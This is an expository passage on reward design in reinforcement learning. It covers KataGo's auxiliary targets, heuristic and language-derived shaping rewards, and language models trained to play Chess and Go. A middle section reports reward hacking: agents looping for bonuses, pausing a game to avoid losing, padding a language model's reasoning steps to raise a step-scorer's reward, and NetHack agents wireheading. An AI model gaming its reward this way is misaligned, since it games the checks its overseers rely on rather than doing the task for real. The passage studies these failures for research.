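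Wu's Go program, KataGo, therefore searches briefly on most turns. At the start of its main training run, it used 600 simulations on a quarter of the turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. This let it finish more than twice as many games as with 600 simulations on every turn. Only positions with a full search went into the training data, so the policy targets remained good. Without this technique, KataGo needed about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength.

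Wu also gave the network more to learn from each finished game. Besides the winner, KataGo predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board. These are called auxiliary targets. They add terms to the loss but leave the reward alone. The ownership term is

−w × Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where the sum runs over every point l and both players p. The number o(l, p) is 1 if the player owns the point at the end, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it, and ô is the network's prediction. The weight w is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board.

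Suppose KataGo predicts the owner of each point with 90 percent confidence and is right everywhere except in one corner, where a group of its stones dies and it loses the game as a result. The result of that one game records only the defeat, which isn't enough to identify the part of the network's evaluation that was wrong. The ownership targets show which points it misjudged. Before weighting, each correctly predicted point adds about 0.1 to the training loss and each point in the corner adds about 2.3, so most of the correction comes from the part of the board that the network misjudged. Wu argues that the network should therefore need fewer games to assign credit correctly.

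Wu trained several versions of KataGo for about two days each, each without one of the techniques. Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo ended up 190 Elo points weaker and needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength, the largest effect of the six changes tested. Without another auxiliary target, predicting the opponent's next move, it needed 1.30 times as much. The ownership and score targets still helped when the programs had reached roughly professional strength, long after they must have learned the basics of territory.

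Multiplied together, the six factors give a speedup of about 9. KataGo's full advantage was larger, since it overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's method, with about a fiftieth of the computation. This took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wu attributes part of the remaining difference to engineering, and suspects that the two-day tests were too short to show the full value of techniques that help more later in training.

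Wu concludes from these results that, as a rule of thumb, if an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events, predicting those events is likely to help. Go fits the rule unusually well because a count of points determines the winner. Chess doesn't break down this way, since checkmate isn't a sum of smaller results in different parts of the board. A designer could still train the network to predict which pieces will survive, but their survival doesn't determine the winner.

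### Predictions to learn and rewards to seek

The ownership targets are as detailed as a dense reward, but they don't reward KataGo for taking territory. If the program gives up a corner and wins, the targets record that the opponent owned the corner, whereas a bonus for territory would have penalized the sacrifice. The targets also come from the finished game, while a shaping reward for territory would have to estimate each area's value during play. A badly chosen prediction target can still waste some of the network's capacity or interfere with what it learns about winning, but it doesn't reward the program for making the predicted event happen.

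The score plays a double role in KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the program's extra outputs as serving only to speed up training. This is true of the ownership output, but KataGo also uses the predicted score when it chooses moves. Its search maximizes the expected value of

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where π is now the usual mathematical constant, x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part is an added reward for points, and c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 after that.

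On a full-size board with c at 0.4, finishing five points ahead of the expected margin adds about 0.066, while winning instead of losing adds 2. Five extra points are therefore worth roughly as much as a 3.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning, and KataGo may give up a little safety for them. The arctan function limits this trade. Finishing fifty points ahead of expectation adds only about 0.31, less than five times as much for ten times the lead, and no margin can make a certain loss better than a certain win. The 9-by-9 program that learned from the score difference alone had no such limit.

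Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for handicap games and for people analyzing their own games. He notes that it also gives the program something to learn in positions that are already won or lost. None of the test runs removed this term alone. Since the term depends on the predicted score, the run without score targets presumably lacked it too, so part of the factor of 1.65 may come from the added reward rather than the predictions.

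Zahavy and colleagues trained one AlphaZero network to play as a team of Chess players with different styles. All but one of the players received an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The network learned a separate value for this reward, and the search combined this value with the usual one, so a player could accept a slightly worse position to be different. The researchers limited the harm to the quality of play by making the reward fall to zero once the players differed by a set amount. The team's best player was 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, and choosing among the players according to the opening raised the advantage to 50 points. The extra reward didn't measure progress toward winning, so its benefit probably came from the wider variety of positions and plans in training.

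### A test against perfect play

Beating every available opponent doesn't show that a program plays perfectly, and nobody can check whether it does in Chess or Go. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on two smaller games, Connect Four and Chomp, for which a solver can calculate the best moves to compare with the program's. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Each move removes one square along with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the top-left square loses.

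One version of each program learned as usual from searches and results. For the other, the researchers added a loss term that raised the probability of the solver's best moves. The search and the value targets stayed the same, so the program was given moves to imitate but no new reward. Each version then played 60 games against itself. The table also includes a test on positions reached by random moves.

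| Game | Training | Moves that matched the solver | Games without a mistake | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Plain | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Plain | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
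| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Chomp results are the more serious failure. The solver counts any winning move as correct and ignores positions that are already lost, so every mismatch gave up a winning position. On both rectangular boards, the plain program made its first mistake on the opening move. On square boards, it chose a winning move whenever it had one in the sample games. Square Chomp has a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side. A 9-by-10 board lacks this symmetry. Showing the network the three most recent positions instead of one didn't help, with match rates of 48.3 and 46.3 percent on the two rectangular boards.

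The Connect Four figure exaggerates the plain program's weakness. The solver picks the fastest win and the slowest loss, so a move that wins a little later counts as a mismatch. A reward that is the same for every win doesn't favor faster wins, as the king game showed. But some Connect Four mismatches did turn a won position into a drawn or lost one.

Kong and colleagues suggest that poor play corrupts the program's training targets. A player in a lost position may still win if the opponent makes a mistake, and the value target then labels the lost position as a win. This happened in 14.4 percent of the lost positions in plain Connect Four games. Adding the solver's moves didn't consistently reduce these errors. The share rose to 17.4 percent in Connect Four and from 3.1 to 14.0 percent in 9-by-10 Chomp, but fell from 4.3 percent to zero in 10-by-11 Chomp. The solver's moves must therefore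 have helped mainly by improving the policy directly.

Training was also very short by AlphaZero's standards, with 7,000 games for each Chomp program and 14,000 for each Connect Four program. The experiment shows that better feedback can help a great deal when training is limited, even in games where the reward comes only at the end. It didn't test whether learning from results would still fall short after millions of games.

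The added signal came from an oracle, a program that had already solved the game. No such program exists for Chess or Go, so advice this good is as hard to get in those games as V*. The learning program's perfect score on the larger Chomp board was also partly due to familiar positions, because it missed 6 of the 35 random ones.

### Starting from misjudged positions

Starting some training games from later positions also makes long games easier to learn, and it needs neither an oracle nor a new reward. It shortens the wait for a result and directs more of the training to difficult parts of the game. AlphaZero, by contrast, starts every training game from the opening position, so it spends much of its time on moves it already plays well. Researchers call the choice of starting positions search control. KataGo started some games from altered positions to get more varied experience, and the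 Generals.io curriculum similarly placed the two generals close together at first.

An earlier method, Go-Exploit, saves positions from previous games and picks among them at random. Tsai and colleagues found that its early advantage over AlphaZero faded during training, probably because the program could already play most of the saved positions well. Their own method looks for positions that the program evaluated inaccurately. After each game, they calculate the regret of each position, which is the average squared difference between the program's evaluations from that point on and the final result. For example, if the program's evaluations predicted a win for thirty moves before it lost, the position where those moves began has high regret.

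The network also learns to rank positions by regret, so the method can pick out promising ones that the search considered but the players never reached. The program keeps the 100 positions with the highest regret and starts half its games from one of them. As the program learns to handle a position, the position's regret falls and a new one eventually replaces it. In 9-by-9 Go, the average regret of the stored positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the list to 0.296 when they left it.

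Tsai and colleagues compared the methods on 9-by-9 Go, 10-by-10 Othello and 11-by-11 Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. With the same number of training positions, their programs finished an average of 77 Elo points ahead of AlphaZero, a lead that corresponds to an expected win rate of about 61 percent. They also further trained a strong 9-by-9 Go program that was winning 69.3 percent of its games against KataGo. More training with AlphaZero's method raised its win rate to 70.2 percent, a gain within the margin of error, while starting from misjudged positions raised it to 78.2 percent. The extra outputs made each round of training about 25 percent slower with the small networks in the first comparison and about 3 percent slower with the larger network in the second.

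## Heuristic rewards: when the measure of progress is an estimate

An agent with a heuristic reward is rewarded for raising an estimate of progress, and usually nothing corrects the estimate if it is wrong. AlphaZero and KataGo also estimate who is winning, but they treat each estimate as a prediction and correct it when the game ends.

A heuristic reward can be inaccurate, which is a different problem from delay. An estimate of territory in Go can be wrong after every move, while the final result is correct by definition, even if it comes after 200 moves. Better credit assignment helps an agent learn from a late result, but if the reward is a wrong estimate, it only helps the agent learn to repeat the estimate's errors. A heuristic reward is still an estimate when it takes context into account, as when a modern Chess program evaluates the whole position instead of adding a fixed bonus for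 a knight.

### How agents exploit an estimate

Agents sometimes raise their reward without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. One way is to collect the same bonus repeatedly, as Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist did by riding in circles. Yang and colleagues describe a boat race in which the agent earned reward for picking up items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, kept collecting the same items, and never finished the race.

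Even a large prize for finishing may not prevent this. Suppose the prize is 10 points and the finish is 50 steps away, while a ten-step loop earns 1 point per lap. With gamma at 0.99, heading straight for the finish is worth about 6.1 points, while circling forever is worth about 9.6.

Similarly, if a second model scores each step of a language model's solution and the training program adds up the scores, the language model can raise its total by writing extra steps with positive scores. An extra step can't raise the minimum score, and Yang and colleagues report that using the minimum of the later scores instead of their sum greatly reduced reward hacking.

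An agent can also delay the end of the episode. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at *Tetris*, it paused the game indefinitely. A winning agent can have a reason to stall too. Suppose a Chess agent gets 1 point for a win and 0.01 for every move on which it is ahead in material, without discounting. It can checkmate now for 1 point, or play on for 100 moves, collect 1 point and then try to win. Playing on has an expected reward of 1.5 points even if it cuts the chance of winning to 50 percent.

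Sometimes the policy that earns the most reward is the wrong one, even though the agent neither loops nor stalls. In a 2017 DeepMind experiment, an agent flipped a brick over because the program calculated its reward for grasping from the wrong point on the brick. This failure can be harder to notice because the episodes end on time and the reward rises as expected.

Potential-based shaping prevents all three from becoming the best policy, but many of the rewards that designers use in practice don't have that form.

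### Why every added reward is a risk

Suppose a designer adds several rewards to the task's own:

R' = R + c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + … + cₙFₙ

A policy change that lowers the true return still raises the total reward if the weighted gains from the other terms exceed the loss. Each new term gives the agent another way to make up that loss. Yang and colleagues argue that a sparse reward is harder to hack because it offers fewer ways to do this. If only the result counts, an agent can't make up for losing by capturing pieces or prolonging the game.

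Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that this risk is hard to avoid. They call a substitute reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a substitute is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

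The theorem doesn't quantify the harm an imperfect reward will do. Training on one often helps at first. Yang and colleagues cite a formal result that when a system uses an imperfect score to select among a language model's answers, true performance rises and then declines as the selection gets stricter. Performance could rise and decline in the same way with a material bonus in Chess, which may suit a beginner but not a stronger player.

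Outcome rewards also have weaknesses. In a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one program learned to win by playing extremely far from the other marks, which crashed its opponents when they tried to represent the board. The reward for winning was correct, but the software that decided the winner had a flaw. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained only on final answers can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning.

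### Chess with a very accurate heuristic

These failures came from crude or faulty rewards. Chess is a good place to test whether a better estimate would help, because Chess programs evaluate positions far better than people do. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such an estimate for reinforcement fine-tuning, the further training of a language model by reinforcement learning on a task reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which have about 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

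Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards for training a model to solve Chess puzzles. Each prompt gave a position and the legal moves, and the model wrote out its reasoning before naming a move. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's correct move and 0 for any other. The graded reward was the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a separate network trained on 15 billion examples rated by Stockfish. On its own, this network solved 95.4 percent of puzzles. Both versions also gave small rewards for using the right format and writing in English.

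The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each prompt several times, here eight, and compares the answers. An answer with reward r gets the credit

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If a model finds the best move in only 2 percent of its attempts, all eight answers miss it about 85 percent of the time. The sparse reward then gives eight zeros, and the model learns nothing about Chess from that position. With the graded reward, four answers might earn 0.3 and four 0.6, so the better half get a credit of 1 and the others −1.

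The graded reward is also closely related to potential-based shaping. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) defines a dense reward for Chess as the change in a program's evaluation of the position, V(s') − V(s). All eight answers start from the same position, so rewarding the estimated chance of winning has the same effect as rewarding the change in it.

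Hwang and colleagues found that the graded reward usually worked better. With the sparse reward, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B failed completely. But even with the graded reward, all the models leveled off at solving about 25 to 30 percent of the test puzzles, while a model rated 1,800 Elo solved 66.5 percent. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct.

Delay between moves can't explain this ceiling, because the program scored every move as soon as the model chose it, and the estimate already took later play into account. Each answer still posed a credit assignment problem, since one reward covered all the reasoning before the move. However, models trained to name the correct move, with no written reasoning and no reinforcement learning, did worse than those trained with the graded reward.

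This was only a partial test of shaping, since even the sparse reward used known best moves instead of game results. It does show that graded judgments from a strong program can help a weak player learn, and that accurate judgments don't guarantee strong play.

### Did the models know too little Chess?

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little Chess in their original training, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. To test the models' knowledge, they gave each one a position and up to five legal moves and asked for the resulting position. All six models, including versions trained to follow instructions, scored 0 percent. They also asked which of two moves was better. The instruction-trained versions scored between 52.0 and 53.7 percent, barely above chance.

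Other results support this. Without the list of legal moves, the models learned nothing meaningful. Hwang and colleagues also trained two of them on about 1,000 examples of Chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3, a much stronger reasoning model. Their explanations became more thorough, but after further training with the graded reward they performed no better than before, and Llama3.1-8B did worse.

The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that reinforcement learning can't supply the missing knowledge. The position test is very strict, since one misplaced piece makes an answer wrong. Training was also short, with 150 updates on 19,200 examples, while the network that supplied the reward had learned from 15 billion. A much longer run might have taught the models more about the board.

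The move notation in the prompts may also have helped the models. In standard Chess notation, "+" marks a check and "#" marks checkmate. The models learned much less with a notation that gives only a move's starting and ending squares. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the standard notation was more common in the models' original training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VAM* that the symbols also give tactical hints. In one published example, a model called a mating move "direct but risky" and then chose it. Some of the models' successes may have come from learning what the symbols meant.

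Liu, He and colleagues (2025) built *ChessArena*, a platform where language models play Chess against each other. They trained Qwen3-8B first on Chess discussions and stronger models' analyses, then with reinforcement learning. To test its knowledge, they named a square and asked it to list the legal moves of the piece there. The share of listed moves that were legal rose from 14.1 to 51.9 percent after the first stage, but only to 52.6 percent after reinforcement learning. The model's choice of moves still improved a great deal during reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that the reward mainly taught it to use what it already knew.

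### The form of the reward

The choice of reward mattered even more in *ChessArena* than for Hwang and colleagues. One version of the reward gave nearly 1 for the best legal move, 0 for the worst and proportional amounts in between, plus 0.1 for the correct format. The other gave 0.1 for the format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves. The table shows how the models chose moves when the prompt listed the legal ones. The last column compares the chance of winning after the model's move with the average for all legal moves.

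| Player | Chose a top-three move | Advantage over the average legal move |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 14.8% | −1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained in Chess | 13.4% | +1.8% |
| After training on Chess text | 23.4% | +15.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rank reward | 12.7% | −9.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning, top-three reward | 40.2% | +41.1% |

The run with the rank reward used 10,000 positions, while the final model, trained with the other reward, used 56,000. This difference could explain a smaller gain, but not why the rank reward undid the earlier training and left the model choosing moves no better than at random.

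Liu and colleagues suspect that ranking every move encouraged reward hacking, because the model could earn a high reward without looking for the best moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, their formula gives about 0.97 to the best move and 0.83 to the fifth-best. If only one move saves the game, the fifth-best move loses but still earns most of the reward. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the whole failure, since a model that settled for fifth-best moves should still beat random play.

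Other experiments suggest that rank rewards can work. Hwang and colleagues compared rewards based on rank with rewards based on the estimated chance of winning and got similar final results, although Llama3.1-8B learned better from the chance of winning throughout training. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also scored moves by rank but trained on other tasks at the same time, such as listing a piece's legal moves and picking the worst of five moves. This reduced reward hacking and produced better moves than training on move choice alone.

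A designer can convert even an accurate evaluation into the wrong reward. Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards based on Stockfish's evaluation: the chance of winning, the rank, and the expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. The expected score gave the best results on puzzles. Rewarding only the chance of winning treats draws and losses alike. Suppose that in a bad position one move is certain to draw and another wins 5 percent of the time and otherwise loses. If the reward is the chance of winning, the risky move gets 0.05 and the drawing move gets 0, even though the drawing move has the higher expected score, 0.5 compared with 0.05.

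The simplest reward in *ChessArena*, given only for top-three moves, also failed. The model soon stopped varying its answers, and training collapsed. Leaving out only the format reward made training unsteady. The successful reward included terms for format and legality, which sped up early learning. Both were based on exact rules, so a model couldn't earn them by exploiting an error in Stockfish's judgment. More terms can therefore help when the program can check them exactly, although a model could still collect 0.4 points for a terrible legal move.

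### Moves the model never tries

A model cannot learn from the evaluation of a move it never tries, even if that evaluation is perfect. In GRPO, if all eight answers name the same move, they get the same reward, so there is no basis for preferring one over another.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by changing the list of moves in the prompt. If none of the model's answers contains the best move, the program removes the moves the model has already tried from the list and asks again. It stops when the model finds the best move or reaches a set number of rounds. Picking a move that isn't on the list brings a penalty. The reward for each allowed move stays the same, but the model has to explore more moves.

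With the same number of answers, the method solved more puzzles than ordinary GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model trained with it outperformed the 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. The method also led to better moves in full games against Stockfish on a weak setting. Poor exploration therefore probably contributed to the ceiling that Hwang and colleagues found. We can't directly compare the two groups' puzzle scores, because Zhang and colleagues tested a single move rather than the whole solution.

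The source of the training positions also affected the results. Training on a fixed set of positions gave better puzzle results, while training on positions from games against Stockfish led to better play in full games. A model can receive an accurate reward for every move and still play poorly in the positions its own moves lead to.

In a small game, training on single moves can carry over well to full games. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports on a 1.5-billion-parameter model playing a board game simple enough for a computer to work out the best moves. The untrained model forfeited 121 of 160 games with illegal or unreadable moves. After training on single moves, it forfeited none of 154 games and chose a best move 77 percent of the time in the games it completed. It still lost 84 games to stronger models.

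### Supplying the knowledge first

A more direct test of the missing-knowledge explanation is to teach a model about the game before giving it the reward. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for Go in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*. They had KataGo analyze 10 million positions and turned the results into short written analyses that named the player to move, followed several possible continuations and chose a move. Before using reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on these analyses, 100,000 Go comments, and examples of mathematical and programming reasoning.

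The reward started at 1 for KataGo's best move, 0.8 for the next two and 0.6 for the rest of its top ten. It dropped by up to 0.1 if the estimated chance of winning was wrong, and by up to another 0.2 if the move wasn't the best, depending on how much worse it was. Any other answer in the right format earned 0.1.

The test counted an answer as correct if it was among KataGo's candidate moves. The models scored between 60 and 70 percent before reinforcement learning. Afterward the smaller one scored 88.1 percent and the larger one 88.6. A program that imitates beginners scored 67.4 percent, and one that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8. When Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning without the Go training, none of the models reached the beginner program's score, including those already trained in long mathematical reasoning. General reasoning skill therefore didn't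 make up for the missing Go knowledge.

The form of the knowledge also mattered. When the first stage taught only the best move, without the analysis, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed below 50 percent even after reinforcement learning. The models also had trouble working out the board from a long list of moves. Adding a grid of the current position to the prompt kept their accuracy high even after 200 moves. This is consistent with the Chess models' failure on the position test.

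Ma and colleagues found that rewarding only the best move, or the top three equally, gave worse results than dividing the top ten into tiers. The smaller adjustments within each tier made no significant difference. In *ChessArena*, by contrast, a reward for the top three worked and a full ranking failed. This may be because the tiers gave partial credit for good moves but little reward for bad ones.

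KataGo supplied the training analyses, the reward and the test answers, so this test can't reveal KataGo's own mistakes. The reward can also be out of proportion to the size of a mistake. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which builds on the smaller of these Go models, notes that small changes in the score can cause large shifts in a Go program's estimated chance of winning. A one-point mistake in a close endgame may therefore remove most of the reward, while a much larger mistake may barely reduce it if the game is already decided.

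The reward also didn't depend on whether the explanation made sense. Strong amateurs judged 96.5 percent of the Go model's sampled moves correct, but only about 55 percent of its explanations. Dionisopoulos and colleagues saw a similar problem in Chess. Models that had first learned to name the best move played well after reinforcement learning, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. Models that had first learned whole sequences of good moves played about as well, trained more steadily, and gave reasoning that was more consistent with their choices. Their best model, with 7 billion parameters, used both kinds of data and beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on several Chess tests.

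### Language models at the board in 2026

The strongest of these language models for Chess did not learn by maximizing a heuristic reward. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a 4-billion-parameter model that connects a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays at a nearly superhuman level even without search. QUEEN first learned to answer questions about the board, such as where the pieces stand, which captures are possible and what the position will be after several moves. It then learned to explain its moves from examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol.

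After this stage, QUEEN had an estimated Lichess rating of 1,782. Without Leela's network, or without the questions about the board, the rating was only 514. This supports the missing-knowledge explanation, although these versions hadn't received any reinforcement learning.

QUEEN then improved through a process similar to AlphaZero's. It suggested three moves in a position and explained the positions they led to. Another language model combined these explanations into one, which QUEEN learned to produce directly. Stockfish's evaluations helped guide this search and filter out bad examples. This heuristic determined which examples QUEEN would learn from, but QUEEN had no score to maximize. It could still learn errors that the filter missed.

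Seven rounds raised QUEEN's rating to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730. The general-purpose models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2,201 and 2,071. These estimates are rough because they come from only 32 games per model, but the general-purpose models had clearly improved a great deal since *ChessArena*, where no language model won a game against a program that plays like an average amateur.

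QUEEN's explanations improved less than its moves. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of Chess concepts and its own explanations 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that QUEEN's mistaken descriptions of tactics can persist from one round to the next, since the training can't teach it concepts it hasn't seen.

In Go, Ma and colleagues' models match professional-level imitators at choosing KataGo's candidate moves. Another approach connects a language model directly to KataGo, as QUEEN does with Leela. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) tested this by predicting human players' moves, which measures imitation and not strength. A 14-billion-parameter model with access to KataGo's internal state predicted 48 percent of moves by mid-level amateurs and 50 percent by strong ones. When the same system received KataGo's top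 moves as text instead, it predicted 36 and 39 percent, respectively.

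## How language is turned into reward

Stockfish and KataGo supplied the rewards in many of those experiments, but few tasks have a program that plays so well. Language-derived shaping creates extra rewards from written instructions or from a person's descriptions of what to do next, which are available for many tasks. A language model can also supply the text, as judgments or as code.

Every method has to connect words to the agent's situation, which researchers call grounding. A program can't use the instruction "Jump over the skull" until it can tell which part of the screen is the skull and which action is a jump.

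### Matching actions to an instruction

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) trained a neural network called LEARN to judge whether an agent is following an instruction. They cut recordings of people playing *Montezuma's Revenge* into three-second clips and paid online workers to write an instruction for each. After filtering, they had 6,870 instructions, some vague or misspelled. They summarized a player's behavior by the share of time steps spent on each of the game's 18 actions. The network learned to distinguish real pairs of behavior and instruction from false ones. The researchers made the false pairs by swapping in another clip's instruction or generating the shares at random.

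While an agent trains, LEARN compares its instruction with everything it has done so far in the episode. The network gives a probability p_R that the two are related and a probability p_U that they aren't. The potential and the shaping reward are

φ(f_t) = p_R(f_t) − p_U(f_t)

R_lang = γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1})

where f_t is the list of action shares at step t. Suppose the instruction is "go to the left and then go down the ladder". If a step to the left raises p_R from 0.6 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and with gamma at 0.99 the agent earns 0.196. If it then steps to the right and p_R drops back to 0.6, it loses 0.202. The reward has the potential-based form, with the agent's past actions counted as part of the state.

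In each of the 15 test tasks, the agent had to get from one place to another, with a reward of 1 only on arrival. After 500,000 steps, agents with language rewards had completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 for agents without them. Goyal and colleagues report a gain of 60 percent, although these averages give 69 percent. The language rewards significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks, slowed it on one and made no clear difference on three.

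LEARN did badly with one description of the task, "Jump once then down". Its reward rose about as much with moving left as with moving down, and hardly at all with jumping on the spot. The researchers suspect this is because players usually jump while moving sideways, and people use the same word for all these jumps. LEARN also doesn't account for objects or the order of events, so it can't distinguish going left and then down from going down and then left, which produce the same share of each action. It probably worked as well as it did because most objects in the game can be used in only one way.

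### Recognizing a described situation

A program can check whether the agent has reached the situation that a command describes. In *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) tried this on BuildMarines, a small task within the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agent has to collect resources and build supply depots and barracks before it can train marines, and it earns a reward only for finished marines.

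The researchers trained one network to turn a command into a list of 256 numbers and another to do the same for a game state. They used 150,000 pairs of commands and states, and adjusted the networks until matching pairs had similar lists and other pairs did not. The agent then received a sequence of commands such as "build a supply depot". Whenever the list for the current state came close enough to the list for the current command, the agent earned a bonus and moved on to the next command.

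By the end of training, these agents built more than 30 marines per episode, while agents without shaping built about 5. When given commands in wording that the networks had never seen, the agents still built 25 to 30. Agents with a hand-coded reward for the same steps learned faster at first, but the narrated agents overtook them after about 70 million of the 90 million training steps. The narrated agents also received the lists of numbers as extra input, so the reward may not explain their lead.

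The hand-coded detectors that supplied the rival reward also labeled the training pairs, so someone had already written a program to recognize each step. Language let people refer to those steps in their own words.

### Answering questions about the instruction

*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) turns an instruction into fill-in-the-blank questions. For "Put the red ball next to the blue box", the program hides each noun and adjective in turn, which makes four questions. After every step, a network tries to predict the missing words from what the agent has seen and done so far. When it gets one right, the agent earns a bonus proportional to the network's confidence, and the program removes that question. If the network can work out the instruction from the agent's behavior, the agent is probably carrying it out.

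The network can also output "no answer yet", which reduces lucky guesses. It learned from recordings of a scripted player, with some random moves mixed in. Without the random moves, the network too often found no answer in the agent's clumsy early attempts, so the agent got few bonuses and learned more slowly.

If the agent succeeds, the program deducts all its bonuses on the last step, adjusted for discounting. A failed episode keeps its bonuses, so they must be too small to make any failure worth more than a success. If λ is the largest bonus for one question, this requires

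λ < γ^H × r_H / k

where H is the step limit, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and k is the number of questions. With gamma at 0.99, a limit of 100 steps, a reward of 0.1 and four questions, each bonus has to stay below about 0.009. The designer can allow larger bonuses by assuming that successful episodes end sooner.

Carta and colleagues tested EAGER on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with instructions in simple artificial English. EAGER mostly learned at least as fast as ELLA, an earlier method in which an expert decides which simpler behaviors to reward, such as picking up keys. EAGER needs no expert, but it used 7,500 recordings per task from a player that could already do the tasks.

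### Scoring and comparing states

A general-purpose language model can judge progress without any recordings. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes giving the model a short description of the state and a subgoal, and asking it to rate from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the subgoal. The score, multiplied by a constant, is the potential Φ(s, g), where g is the subgoal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s' is γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g).

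The argument that wrong scores can't change the best policies relies on the scores cancelling over an episode, which they do only while the subgoal stays the same. Suppose there is no discounting, and the agent finishes "pick up the key" with a score of 1, then starts "open the door" with a score of 0. The next step subtracts the door score instead of the key score, so the agent keeps the point for the key as a bonus. One remedy is to define the potential as the number of completed subgoals plus the progress on the current one, and to use the new subgoal when scoring the new state.

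Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If the program stores one score for each state, errors in the scores cancel, as they do with any other potential. If it queries the model again each time, a state might score 0.7 when the agent arrives and 0.5 when it leaves, leaving the agent with 0.2 of extra reward. Random errors average out over many episodes, but they make individual updates noisier.

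Another way to handle unreliable answers is to ask which of two states is better. A common statistical model assumes that the judge prefers state a to state b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(Φ(a) − Φ(b)))

If the judge prefers *a* in 75 percent of its answers, the difference in potential is about 1.1. If its answers split evenly, the difference is 0, so a judge that is guessing adds little reward. A judge that makes the same mistake every time still produces a large reward for the wrong state. The judge for Freeciv also used comparisons.

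Hounwanou and colleagues haven't shown that their scores speed up learning. They turned shaping off in their one training experiment because calling the language model twice at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The experiment did expose a wording problem. The model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", but the program that checked for completion searched for phrases such as "pick up" or "unlock the door". The program detected no completed subgoals in three training runs.

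Agents can also exploit rewards based on a language model's preferences. Motif, a method tested on the dungeon game *NetHack*, has a language model judge the messages that appear after the agent's actions. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* reports that agents trained this way learned a strange strategy that used in-game hallucinations to get reward. The agents found it by trial and error, without the language model suggesting it, which they could do because the shaping reward had made them more capable in general.

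### Writing the reward as a program

A language model can write a reward function once, as ordinary code, which is faster than querying the model at every step. The model receives a description of the task and a list of the variables the code may read, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. For the locked-door task, it might write a function that gives 0.2 points the first time the agent picks up the key. After a training run, the model can revise the code based on the results.

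*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) describes two earlier systems of this type. Text2Reward generates code from a description of the task and a compact summary of the environment. Eureka uses GPT-4 to write hundreds of candidate reward functions, tests them in parallel simulations and refines the most successful ones. Neither system is limited to potential-based rewards, so a mistake in the code can change which policy is best.

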